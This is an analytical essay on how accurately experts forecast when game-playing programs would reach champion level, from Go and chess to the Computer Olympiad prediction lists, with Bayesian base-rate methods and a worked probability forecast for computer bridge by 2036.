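Jonathan Schaeffer of the Chinook project wrote in 2001 that a champion-level Go program would take many decades. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who had designed the chips for Deep Blue, wrote in *Cracking Go* (2007) that he expected one within ten years. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years, and added that he did not like making predictions. In early 2015 Brundage asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work on the poker program Cepheus, and Bowling said it would take five years at most.

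| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date implied | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 1990s onward | about 2035 | 19 years too late |
| Schaeffer | 2001 | 2031 or later | at least 15 years too late |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu | 2007 | by 2017 | correct |
| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | 8 years too late |
| Bowling | 2015 | by 2020 | correct |

(The entry for Schaeffer reads "many decades" as at least three.)

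The two correct forecasts were upper limits, so any date up to the limit would have made them correct. Coulom gave a single figure, which looks less bad if we allow for some uncertainty around it. If he meant an even chance of success within ten years, with a constant hazard rate, his forecast implied about a 12 percent chance of success within 22 months, as happened.

Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method. He argued that chess programs had never got far by imitating people's selective thinking, and he expected massive search like Deep Blue's to work in Go too. AlphaGo instead relied on a neural network to ignore most legal moves, so Hsu's correct date is weak evidence that he understood what Go required.

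Bowling had information that Coulom lacked, because DeepMind and the Edinburgh researchers had both published papers in December 2014, between the two forecasts, showing that neural networks could choose good Go moves. Bowling's forecast was also published only after AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, in an essay by Brundage arguing that the win was less surprising than people thought. Brundage therefore had a reason to remember short estimates, just as DeepMind had a reason to repeat long ones. He knew of no rigorous attempt to survey experts about Go, and he suspected that claims of a general expectation of a long wait rested on cherry-picked opinions. The table has the same weakness, since its five entries are the forecasts that somebody found worth repeating. Three of them were too late, but we can infer little from that about what most experts believed.

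Even a well-informed observer could not know about DeepMind's unpublished progress. In lecture slides dated 22 October 2015, Tsan-sheng Hsu, the computer scientist whose figures for game complexity appear above, wrote that Go had lacked a major breakthrough since 2012. This was a fair summary of what was public, but AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui in private earlier that month.

### Forecasts that came too early

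The best-known wrong forecast about chess was too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. A machine beat the champion 39 years later, so their forecast was 29 years too early, a bigger error than Levy's on Go. McCarthy and Michie were also too early in predicting that a program would beat Levy, a much easier target because he was a strong national player but not a contender for the world title.

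Most voters in the 2012 forum poll on Go programs were too hopeful as well.

### Two lists made in advance

Forecasts about single games are prone to selection bias, because they usually survive by being retold after the outcome is known. A list of forecasts covering many games for the same year is less prone to it. In 1990 Allis, van den Herik and Herschberg predicted how strong programs would be at 16 games in 2000. Ten years later van den Herik, Uiterwijk and van Rijswijck did the same for 15 games in 2010. Tsan-sheng Hsu reproduces both lists.

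The 1990 list covered the games of the Computer Olympiad, an annual contest between programs, so programmers were already working on each one. Allis (1994) made another set of predictions for 2000 in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*. The thesis also reports that van den Herik estimated in a 1991 lecture that it would take several hundred years to build an artificial judge, so he was not an enthusiast about AI as a whole.

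Both lists use five levels, from highest to lowest: solved, definitely better than the best human, equal to the best human, grandmaster and amateur. We count a forecast as a hit if the best program was at the predicted level at the end of the target year. A forecast was too early if the best program was still below that level, and too late if it had already passed it. A good club player would meet the definition of a grandmaster as someone who beats most human players, so we require roughly the strength of a professional. We left two games in each list unscored because they had too little public testing near the target date for us to judge them fairly.

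For 2000, the scores are as follows.

| Predicted level | Hit | Too early | Too late | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solved | Connect Four, Qubic, Nine Men's Morris, Go-Moku | Awari | | |
| above the best human | checkers, Othello, Scrabble | backgammon | Renju | |
| equal to the best human | chess | | | 10 by 10 draughts |
| grandmaster | | bridge, 9 by 9 Go | | Chinese chess |
| amateur | 19 by 19 Go | | | |

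For 2010, they are:

| Predicted level | Hit | Too early | Too late | Not scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| solved | Awari, checkers | Othello | | |
| above the best human | chess, Scrabble, backgammon, Lines of Action | | | 10 by 10 draughts |
| equal to the best human | 9 by 9 Go | Chinese chess, Hex | | Amazons |
| grandmaster | shogi | bridge | | |
| amateur | 19 by 19 Go | | | |

Forecasts about solving games are the easiest to score because a proof has a date. *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (Müller, 2023) lists the relevant proofs. In 2002 researchers used 144 processors to work out the value of all 889 billion positions that can arise in Awari, an African game of sowing and capturing stones. They finished two years after the first list's target date and well before the second's. Checkers followed in 2007. The proof for Othello, which is still a preprint, came 13 years after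 the target date and took three supercomputers. Researchers solved the three games in order of the number of possible positions, from Awari with the fewest to Othello with the most.

New methods can also help programs win at a game without helping much to solve it. The neural networks that transformed Go had done little for proofs by 2023. As Müller explains, a program that only has to play well can search a narrow range of moves for both sides, but a proof must cover every move available to the losing side, including bad ones. Networks are also slow to evaluate positions, which matters more when a proof has so many to check.

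Several of the other scores depend on judgment. We scored the 2000 forecast for 9 by 9 Go as too early because programs reached master level on that board only after 2006. We counted the 2010 forecast as a hit mainly because Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun in 2009. Shogi programs were claimed to be as strong as a low-ranking professional in 2007, and they beat a women's professional in 2010. Hsu rated Chinese chess programs at professional 7 dan from 2007 but still described the work as in progress, which we took to mean that they had not caught the champion. A more generous judge might score that forecast as a hit. We counted backgammon as a hit for 2010 because TD-Gammon may already have been better than any human in 1998 and programs had 12 more years to improve, though no match settled the question.

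Of the 14 scored forecasts in the 1990 list, nine were right, four were too early, and one was too late. Of the 13 in the later list, nine were right and the other four were too early. Overall, 18 of the 27 forecasts were right, or 67 percent.

Six of those hits took no foresight. Connect Four and Qubic, a three-dimensional form of tic-tac-toe, had been solved before 1990. Programs were already better than people at Scrabble and Lines of Action by about 2000, and Go programs already played at amateur level when each list was made. The amateur level is also very broad. According to computer-go.info, two of three trainee professionals lost to the Go program Handtalk in 1995 after giving it a head start of 13 stones. Three years later, an amateur of modest rank gave a commercial version 20 stones and won. Both results are consistent with amateur-level play. Without those six hits, the experts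 were right 12 times out of 21, or 57 percent.

Eight of the nine misses were too early. If each miss had been equally likely to be too early or too late, at least eight of the nine would miss in the same direction about 4 percent of the time. The evidence is a little weaker than this figure suggests, because two of the misses were about bridge.

The scale also makes errors more likely to be too early than too late. No program can do better than solve a game, and a program predicted to be above the best human can beat that forecast only by solving the game. The ten scored forecasts at the three lower levels avoid this problem. Five were hits, five were too early and none was too late, so the experts did expect more progress than came, at least in the games they got wrong.

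But both target years fell before neural networks changed how programs played most board games. Forecasters making a similar list in 2010 for 2020 might easily have underestimated programs at Go, shogi and poker alike. Errors within one list tend to go in the same direction because programs for different games use the same methods and computers, so 27 forecasts contain much less information than 27 independent ones would.

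### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016, shortly after the Lee match, and received 352 responses. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, reanalyzed the answers and ran a second survey in late 2019. These surveys avoid the problem of retold forecasts because the questions and answers were recorded before anyone knew the outcomes.

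For each milestone, some respondents named the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of success, and others gave the chance of success by three fixed dates. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve with two parameters to each person's answers, then took the median of each parameter to get a curve for the group.

One milestone was for a program to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games without any game-specific knowledge. The 2016 group gave this a 50 percent chance of happening by late 2033. DeepMind's Agent57 met the milestone in 2020, about 13 years earlier, on the standard set of 57 games.

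Programs had already mastered most of the Atari games when the researchers answered. Brundage noted in March 2016 that the best programs' typical score across the games was well above the human level and that only a few games remained. The forecast was therefore about the hardest few. The date when a program masters *all* of a set of games depends on the hardest one, and a single new idea about that game can bring the date forward by years.

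Across all the milestones in the survey, the same group expected more progress than occurred. Adding up its probabilities that each milestone would be reached by a certain date gives the total it expected by then. (Three milestones with chances of 60, 30 and 10 percent, for example, give an expected total of one.) The group expected researchers to reach 3.92 milestones by January 2022, and they had reached two. If the probabilities were right and the milestones independent, a total of two or fewer would occur up to about 25 percent of the time. The shortfall therefore doesn't show that the group was overconfident, but it gives no support to the idea that AI researchers generally expect progress to be slower than it is.

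In the original analysis of the 2016 survey, respondents also expected that by about 2022 a program would beat the best StarCraft II players when given a video of the screen. Nobody had demonstrated this by then, although AlphaStar came close to champion level under different conditions in 2019. Respondents expected it to take until about 2034 for a program to beat the best Go players after training on only as many games as those players had played. AlphaGo's victory did not settle this question because it learned from millions of games.

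A group's date also depends on how researchers ask for it and combine the answers. When the survey asked about writing a bestselling novel, the original analysis of the 2016 answers gave a 50 percent chance by 2049, and the later analysis of the same answers gave 2059. The group surveyed in 2019 gave 2034. Zhang and colleagues also found that people who named years for fixed probabilities gave waits 57 percent shorter than people who named probabilities for fixed years, enough to turn 20 years into less than nine. They measured this difference for human-level AI, and it may be smaller for games. Still, part of the 13-year error on Atari could come from the survey's method.

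### Did the forecasters all overlook investment?

Levy blamed his error on an investment he had not foreseen, and this explanation has some support in Go. Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, recalled a gathering of experts about a year before AlphaGo's first victory. They generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go, but they did not know that one was under way. Coulom's estimate of ten years may have been reasonable for teams like his own.

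DeepMind's investment accounts for only part of these errors. On the rough estimate above, Go programs would have reached champion level by about 2020 without DeepMind, so the company brought the date forward by about four years. That is half of Coulom's eight-year error but only about a fifth of Levy's 19-year error. If the small teams had needed until 2025, DeepMind would account for nine of Levy's 19 years, which is still less than half.

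DeepMind also made other forecasts come true. Without it, there would probably have been no champion-level program by 2017, Feng-hsiung Hsu's limit, and there might not have been one by 2020, Bowling's limit. Neither is known to have predicted that a large company would get involved. If Levy is partly excused for not foreseeing DeepMind, Hsu and Bowling should get less credit for being right.

The explanation fits poorly outside Go. The survey's Atari date was 13 years too late, but DeepMind had published its first Atari results in 2013, so the respondents could see that a well-funded team was at work. StarCraft II is an even better test because a large new investment did arrive after the survey, when DeepMind announced its project a few months later, in November 2016. The forecast was still too early. In the two lists, only the forecast for Renju, a stricter form of Go-Moku, was too late.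 Two researchers solved Renju by combining search with knowledge of the game.

The explanation could also cover forecasts that were too early, if the expected investment never came. This is plausible for Hex and bridge, which few people worked on. It is much less plausible for Simon and Newell's chess forecast, since programmers worked hard on chess for decades after 1958 but lacked fast enough computers. And if we attribute every forecast that was too late to more investment than expected, and every one that was too early to less, the explanation can fit any result. To test it, we would need to know how much effort each forecaster assumed, which hardly any of them wrote down.

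The errors seem more alike than they are, partly because people repeat only some of them. AlphaGo's victory made the pessimistic forecasts about Go famous, while people repeat Simon and Newell's forecast as a warning against optimism about AI. Few people mention the 1990 prediction that bridge programs would reach grandmaster strength by 2000, although it was just as wrong and programs had still not mastered the game 26 years later. Three of the five dates for Go in the table were too late, compared with one of the 27 scored forecasts in the lists.

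## How should the uncertainty be expressed?

Levy's forecast of 2035 and Coulom's forecast of ten years had no range, so nobody can tell how surprised either man should have been in 2016. A base rate of 0.118 a year, calculated from four successes in 34 project-years, has the same problem. Even if that rate were exactly right, another 34 project-years could easily produce two successes or six.

### An interval for the base rate

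A forecaster can treat the hazard rate h as unknown and give every possible value a weight. The weights chosen before looking at any project are the prior. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice when there is little else to go on, makes the weight proportional to 1/√h. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the four projects, h^4 × e^(−34h), gives

h^3.5 × e^(−34h).

The posterior, meaning the weights on possible success rates after seeing the data, is a gamma distribution, Gamma(4.5, 34). The 4.5 is the four successes plus half a success from the prior, and the 34 is the number of project-years. The average rate is 4.5/34, or 0.132 a year, and 90 percent of the weight lies between about 0.05 and 0.25. The median project takes 14 years at the low end of that range and less than three at the high end.

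The chance that a new project is still unfinished after t years is the average of e^(−ht) over all these rates h, which is (34/(34 + t))^4.5. For five years this is (34/39)^4.5, or 54 percent, so the chance of success within five years is 46 percent.

| Years since the project began | Chance of success, rate fixed at 0.118 | Chance of success, rate uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21% | 23% |
| 5 | 44% | 46% |
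| 10 | 69% | 69% |
| 20 | 90% | 88% |
| 40 | 99% | 97% |

Allowing for uncertainty in the rate hardly changes the forecast for the first ten years. It matters more later, because the true rate may be low. It raises the chance that a project is still unfinished after 40 years from about 1 percent to 3 percent.

The choice of prior has a modest effect. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, prefer weights proportional to 1/h, which give the same answers whether the forecaster counts in years or in months. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the classic tool for this kind of estimate, the answers depend on the unit of time. After S successes in T trials, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). In their example, a region has had no earthquake for ten years. Treating the decade as one trial gives a 33 percent chance of an earthquake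 in the next decade, while treating each year as a trial gives 48 percent.

For the four game projects, the 1/h prior gives a 64 percent chance of success within ten years. Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary success to the count so that the formula also works when there have been no real ones. This raises the chance to 72 percent. The Jeffreys prior gives a chance between the two.

They also warn against counting a success that was used to choose the start of the record. If a forecaster measures how often programs master a new game, starting in 1994 because Chinook won its title that year, the record is certain to include Chinook's success, so only later successes count as evidence about the rate. The four project durations don't need this correction because each is measured from when work on the project began.

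The choice of cases matters more than the prior. Including bridge, which had gone 16 years without success by 2014, changes the posterior to Gamma(4.5, 50). The interval for the success rate becomes 0.03 to 0.17 a year, and the chance of success within ten years falls from 69 to 56 percent.

### Will anybody start?

All these figures apply only once a project has begun. A forecaster considering Go at the start of 2014 also had to allow for the time before someone started one.

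Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of starting each year and, once started, succeeds at a rate of 0.118 a year. The chance that it starts within two years is 1 − 0.9^2, or 19 percent. If it does, it will have about one year left on average, which gives it an 11 percent chance of success. The chance of success within two years is therefore 0.19 × 0.11, or about 2 percent. If the project were already under way, the chance would be 21 percent.

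For longer periods, let s be the rate at which projects start, which is −ln 0.9, or 0.105, when the yearly chance is 10 percent. Then

chance of success within t years = 1 − (h × e^(−st) − s × e^(−ht)) / (h − s).

| Chance per year that a project starts | Success within 2 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 6% | 18% |
| 10% | 2% | 11% | 31% |
| 20% | 4% | 19% | 47% |
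| 50% | 10% | 34% | 63% |
| project already under way | 21% | 44% | 69% |

The 10 percent is an assumption with little historical support. If no large team took up Go between 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search appeared, and the end of 2013, then eight years passed without a start. The Jeffreys prior then gives a 6 percent chance of a start in the following year. Counting all 46 years since the first Go program gives 1 percent. A forecaster in 2014 could have defended a higher figure, but only by arguing that neural networks had just succeeded with images and that technology companies were hiring people who understood them.

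Companies also keep projects secret, as DeepMind did. Suppose a forecaster had thought there was a 30 percent chance that somebody was already working on Go, and that the chance of success within two years was 21 percent with an existing project and 2 percent without one. The overall chance would then have been 0.3 × 21 + 0.7 × 2, or about 8 percent, most of it from the possibility that a project already existed.

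### Projects that need time to build up

Instead of a constant rate of success, a forecast can assume two steps in sequence, such as a good evaluation followed by a good search. If the steps are equally hard, the four projects completed eight steps in 34 years, a rate r of 0.235 steps per year. The chance of finishing both steps within t years is 1 − e^(−rt) × (1 + rt), which gives 8 percent within two years, 33 percent within five and 68 percent within ten.

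The build-up period greatly affects a two-year forecast but barely affects a ten-year one. The four durations are about three times as probable under the two-step model as under a constant rate. Adding AlphaGo's two years lowers that ratio to about 2.6, so the two-step model still fits somewhat better, but five cases are too few to settle which model is right.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, examined longer chains of steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He compared a ten-step model with a one-step model after giving both the same chance of success within 100 years. The ten-step model had a lower yearly chance for roughly the first 50 years, then a higher one, by a factor of at most about two. The later difference was this small because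 someone who knows only that the work is unfinished can't tell whether nine steps remain or one. A games forecaster often knows more about what remains. In bridge, for example, programs already play the cards very well but still bid badly.

### Several teams, and units of effort

Several teams may work on a game at once, as they did on Go in 2015. If two independent teams each have a success rate of 0.118 per year, their combined rate is 0.236, and the chance that at least one succeeds within two years is 38 percent. Real teams are not fully independent, because they read the same papers and buy the same computers. If both are stuck because they lack the same idea, the second team adds almost nothing, and the chance stays near the 21 percent that one team would have alone.

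A team of 12 should also count for more than one programmer, and one way to do this is to measure effort in researcher-years. Deep Blue and Logistello together took about 30 researcher-years, which gives 2/30, or 0.067 successes per researcher-year. At that rate, 12 people working for two years would have an 80 percent chance of success. This estimate is much too confident, partly because it uses only two successes. It also assumes that 12 people achieve in one year what one person achieves in 12.

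To allow for diminishing returns, Davidson prefers to count each 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far as one trial, and he assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success. Suppose a team adds 24 researcher-years to a game that has received only six. The total grows fivefold, which counts as 162 trials. If the game has already received 100 researcher-years, the same team adds only 22 trials. This fits the idea that computer Go progressed quickly because so few people had worked on it, although nobody has tested whether a 1 percent increase is equally promising in every game.

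He made the same calculation with computing power, counting each 1 percent increase in the largest amount used to develop any one AI system as a trial. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4 percent when he counted calendar years, 8 percent with researcher-years and 15 percent with computing power. The number of researchers and the computing power available to them were growing fast, so he expected many more trials before 2036 than the calendar alone would suggest. These estimates date from 2021 and deliberately leave out evidence of how capable AI systems had become.

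### How much should failure lower the estimate?

Davidson calls his starting points semi-informative priors because they use a little outside information, but no details of the work itself. Besides the unit of effort, the forecaster chooses a date from which to count failures, a chance of success on the first trial, and a number of "virtual successes", which sets how firmly to hold to that first chance. If the first chance is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance on the next trial is

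1 / (N + n/v).

If a game has a first-year chance of 1/9, close to the base rate for focused projects, then after 28 failed years the chance for the next year is 1/37 with one virtual success, 1/65 with half of one and about 1/16 with four. Davidson favors between half and one for AGI. He would use more virtual successes if the past cases were all about equally hard and closely resembled the new one, because a failure would then reflect luck more than difficulty.

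The number of virtual successes should be small because hard games differ greatly from one another. The posterior Gamma(4.5, 34) has 4.5 virtual successes, which reflects the uncertainty in estimating the average rate from four cases but not how far a particular game's rate may lie from that average. With one virtual success and the same 8.5 years per success, a new project's chance of finishing within ten years is 10/18.5, or 54 percent, instead of 69 percent. The lower figure is better for a forecaster who can't say whether the new game is more like Othello or more like bridge.

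Laplace's rule starts from a 50 percent chance of success in the first year. Davidson points out that this implies a 91 percent chance within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious project. Because its starting estimate is so high, the rule can remain too optimistic even after a long run of failures.

### Mixing several reference classes

Davidson estimated a first-trial chance from each of several reference classes, then weighted the estimates by how relevant he thought each class was. One class is famous mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians resolve at a rate of about one in 170 a year. He had better data for this class than for any other but considered it the least relevant to AGI. He combined the classes by judgment because he did not find a precise formula useful.

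A games forecaster can give explicit weights to different ways of counting cases. The example below applies illustrative weights to three of the earlier ways, for a project that begins in January 2014.

| Cases counted | Chance per year | Weight | Success within 10 years | Unfinished after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| four successes | 0.118 | 50% | 69% | 3% |
| with bridge | 0.080 | 30% | 55% | 9% |
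| with bridge and 50 Go programs | 0.027 | 20% | 23% | 45% |
| weighted mixture | | | 56% | 13% |

The forecaster should average the probabilities in each column, not the yearly rates. At the average rate of 0.088, only 7 percent of projects would be unfinished after 30 years, about half the figure for the mixture.

The mixture has a longer tail because projects with a high rate tend to finish early. After ten years without success, the weight on the slowest class rises from 20 to 35 percent, and the chance of success in the next ten years falls from 56 to 49 percent. Under a single constant rate, that chance would stay the same.

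The weights also show what two forecasters disagree about. A forecaster who would exclude the hobby and commercial Go programs of the 1990s from the class can redistribute the last weight among the others in proportion, which raises the ten-year chance to 64 percent.

### Conditional forecasts, and how to score them

Brundage wanted researchers to publish regular forecasts for different levels of effort, data and hardware. Without them, he argued, a breakthrough may seem more surprising than it should. For Go in January 2014, such a forecast might have had two parts:

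- There is a 19 percent chance that a team of at least ten people will take up Go by the end of 2015.
- If one does, there is a 46 percent chance that its program will win a match of at least five games against a top professional within five years of the start.

Both statements give a date and an event that an outsider can check. The Brier score is a simple way to score them. It is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. DeepMind made both events happen, so the first forecast scores (1 − 0.19)^2, or 0.66, and the second scores (1 − 0.46)^2, or 0.29. Most of the error was about whether anybody would start, which a single date for Go, like Levy's 2035, would not have shown.

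If no team had taken up Go, only the first forecast could have been scored, because the second's condition would not have been met. One game is also too little evidence to judge a forecaster by, since events with a 19 percent chance should happen about a fifth of the time.

Long forecasts are also hard to check, because the result may be decades away. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed put checking partly unresolved forecasts among their highest priorities. Stating a chance for each year helps, because the forecast can then be checked against the years that have already passed. Suppose one forecaster gives a project a rate of 0.118 a year and another gives it 0.03. Five years without success had a 56 percent chance under the first forecast and an 86 percent chance under the second. Those five years favor the second forecast by about 1.5 to 1, which is worth recording but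 far from decisive.

Each success adds one to the posterior's first parameter, and each project-year adds one to the second. If a new project succeeds after two years, as AlphaGo did, Gamma(4.5, 34) becomes Gamma(5.5, 36), and the average rate rises from 0.132 to 0.153. If the project is still unfinished after two years, the posterior becomes Gamma(4.5, 36), and the average falls to 0.125. With the full list of cases to 2026, seven successes in 89.5 project-years, the average is 0.084 and the 90 percent interval is 0.04 to 0.14.

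### A forecast for bridge

A forecast should first define what counts as mastering the game. After NooK's win at bridge card play, Fortune (2022) quoted Noam Brown, co-creator of the poker program Pluribus, as still calling bridge "an unsolved challenge for A.I." He considered bidding the hardest part, and thought playing with human partners was much harder than playing with a fixed program. *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding* (2020) mentions expert pairs who have hundreds of pages of notes on their bids.

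This forecast covers the easier version, in which programs partner each other. The question is whether, by October 2036, a team of programs will beat a team of the world's leading players over at least 200 deals, with normal bidding and full disclosure of what the bids mean. No such win was known as of October 2026.

Researchers disagree about how much programs have improved at bridge bidding. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025), a paper on solving bridge deals when all the cards are visible, describes virtually no progress in bidding since 1996. That is too strong, because the program in *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* beat WBridge5 by 1.24 international match points (the scoring unit for team matches) per deal over 1,000 deals, compared with 0.85 for the previous best. But nobody can use a program's lead over WBridge5 to estimate its chance against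 champions without games that connect WBridge5's level to theirs.

For games other than bridge, the list to 2026 has seven successes in 61.5 project-years, or one per 8.8 project-years. We give this rate the weight of only one virtual success because the games differ so much.

If all 28 years since 1998 count as failed effort at bridge, a project already under way has a 21 percent chance of success within ten years (10/(8.8 + 28 + 10)). If only seven years count, three of work on GIB to 2001 and four of NukkAI's work to 2022, the chance is 39 percent. If methods have changed so much that no earlier failure counts, it is 53 percent. Weighting these cases at 40, 40 and 20 percent gives an overall chance of 35 percent.

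We assume a 30 percent chance that a focused project is under way in October 2026 and, if not, a 10 percent chance each year that one starts. If no project is under way yet, the ten-year chance of mastery falls from 35 to 15 percent. The overall chance is therefore 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 15, or 21 percent.

We give a 30 percent chance that, within ten years and without a dedicated bridge project, a general AI model will succeed at bridge, either by learning to play or by writing a strong program with little human help. This figure is a judgment, because past projects provide no base rate for it. The rapid rise in general models' scores on unfamiliar puzzle games supports a higher figure, but the bridge players that language models devised in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* lost heavily to WBridge5 however much they searched.

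If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.79 × 0.70, or 45 percent. They probably aren't fully independent, since better general methods would also help a bridge team, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Success through a bridge project | Success by either route |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21% | 45% |
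| a project is known to be under way | 35% | 54% |
| projects start with a 3% chance a year | 14% | 40% |
| all 28 past years count as failures | 12% | 39% |
| no past years count | 33% | 53% |
| general models have a 10% chance | 21% | 29% |
| general models have a 60% chance | 21% | 68% |

The assumption about general models affects the result most, and the history of games provides the least evidence about it. A forecaster who wants to improve on the 45 percent estimate should therefore start by testing general models on bidding, since the tests are inexpensive and can be repeated with each new model.

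The conditional forecast depends less on that assumption. If a focused project is under way, it has a 35 percent chance of producing the winning team within ten years. After five years without success, the weights on the three ways of counting bridge's past shift to about 45, 39 and 16 percent, and the project's chance of succeeding in the next ten years falls to 28 percent.
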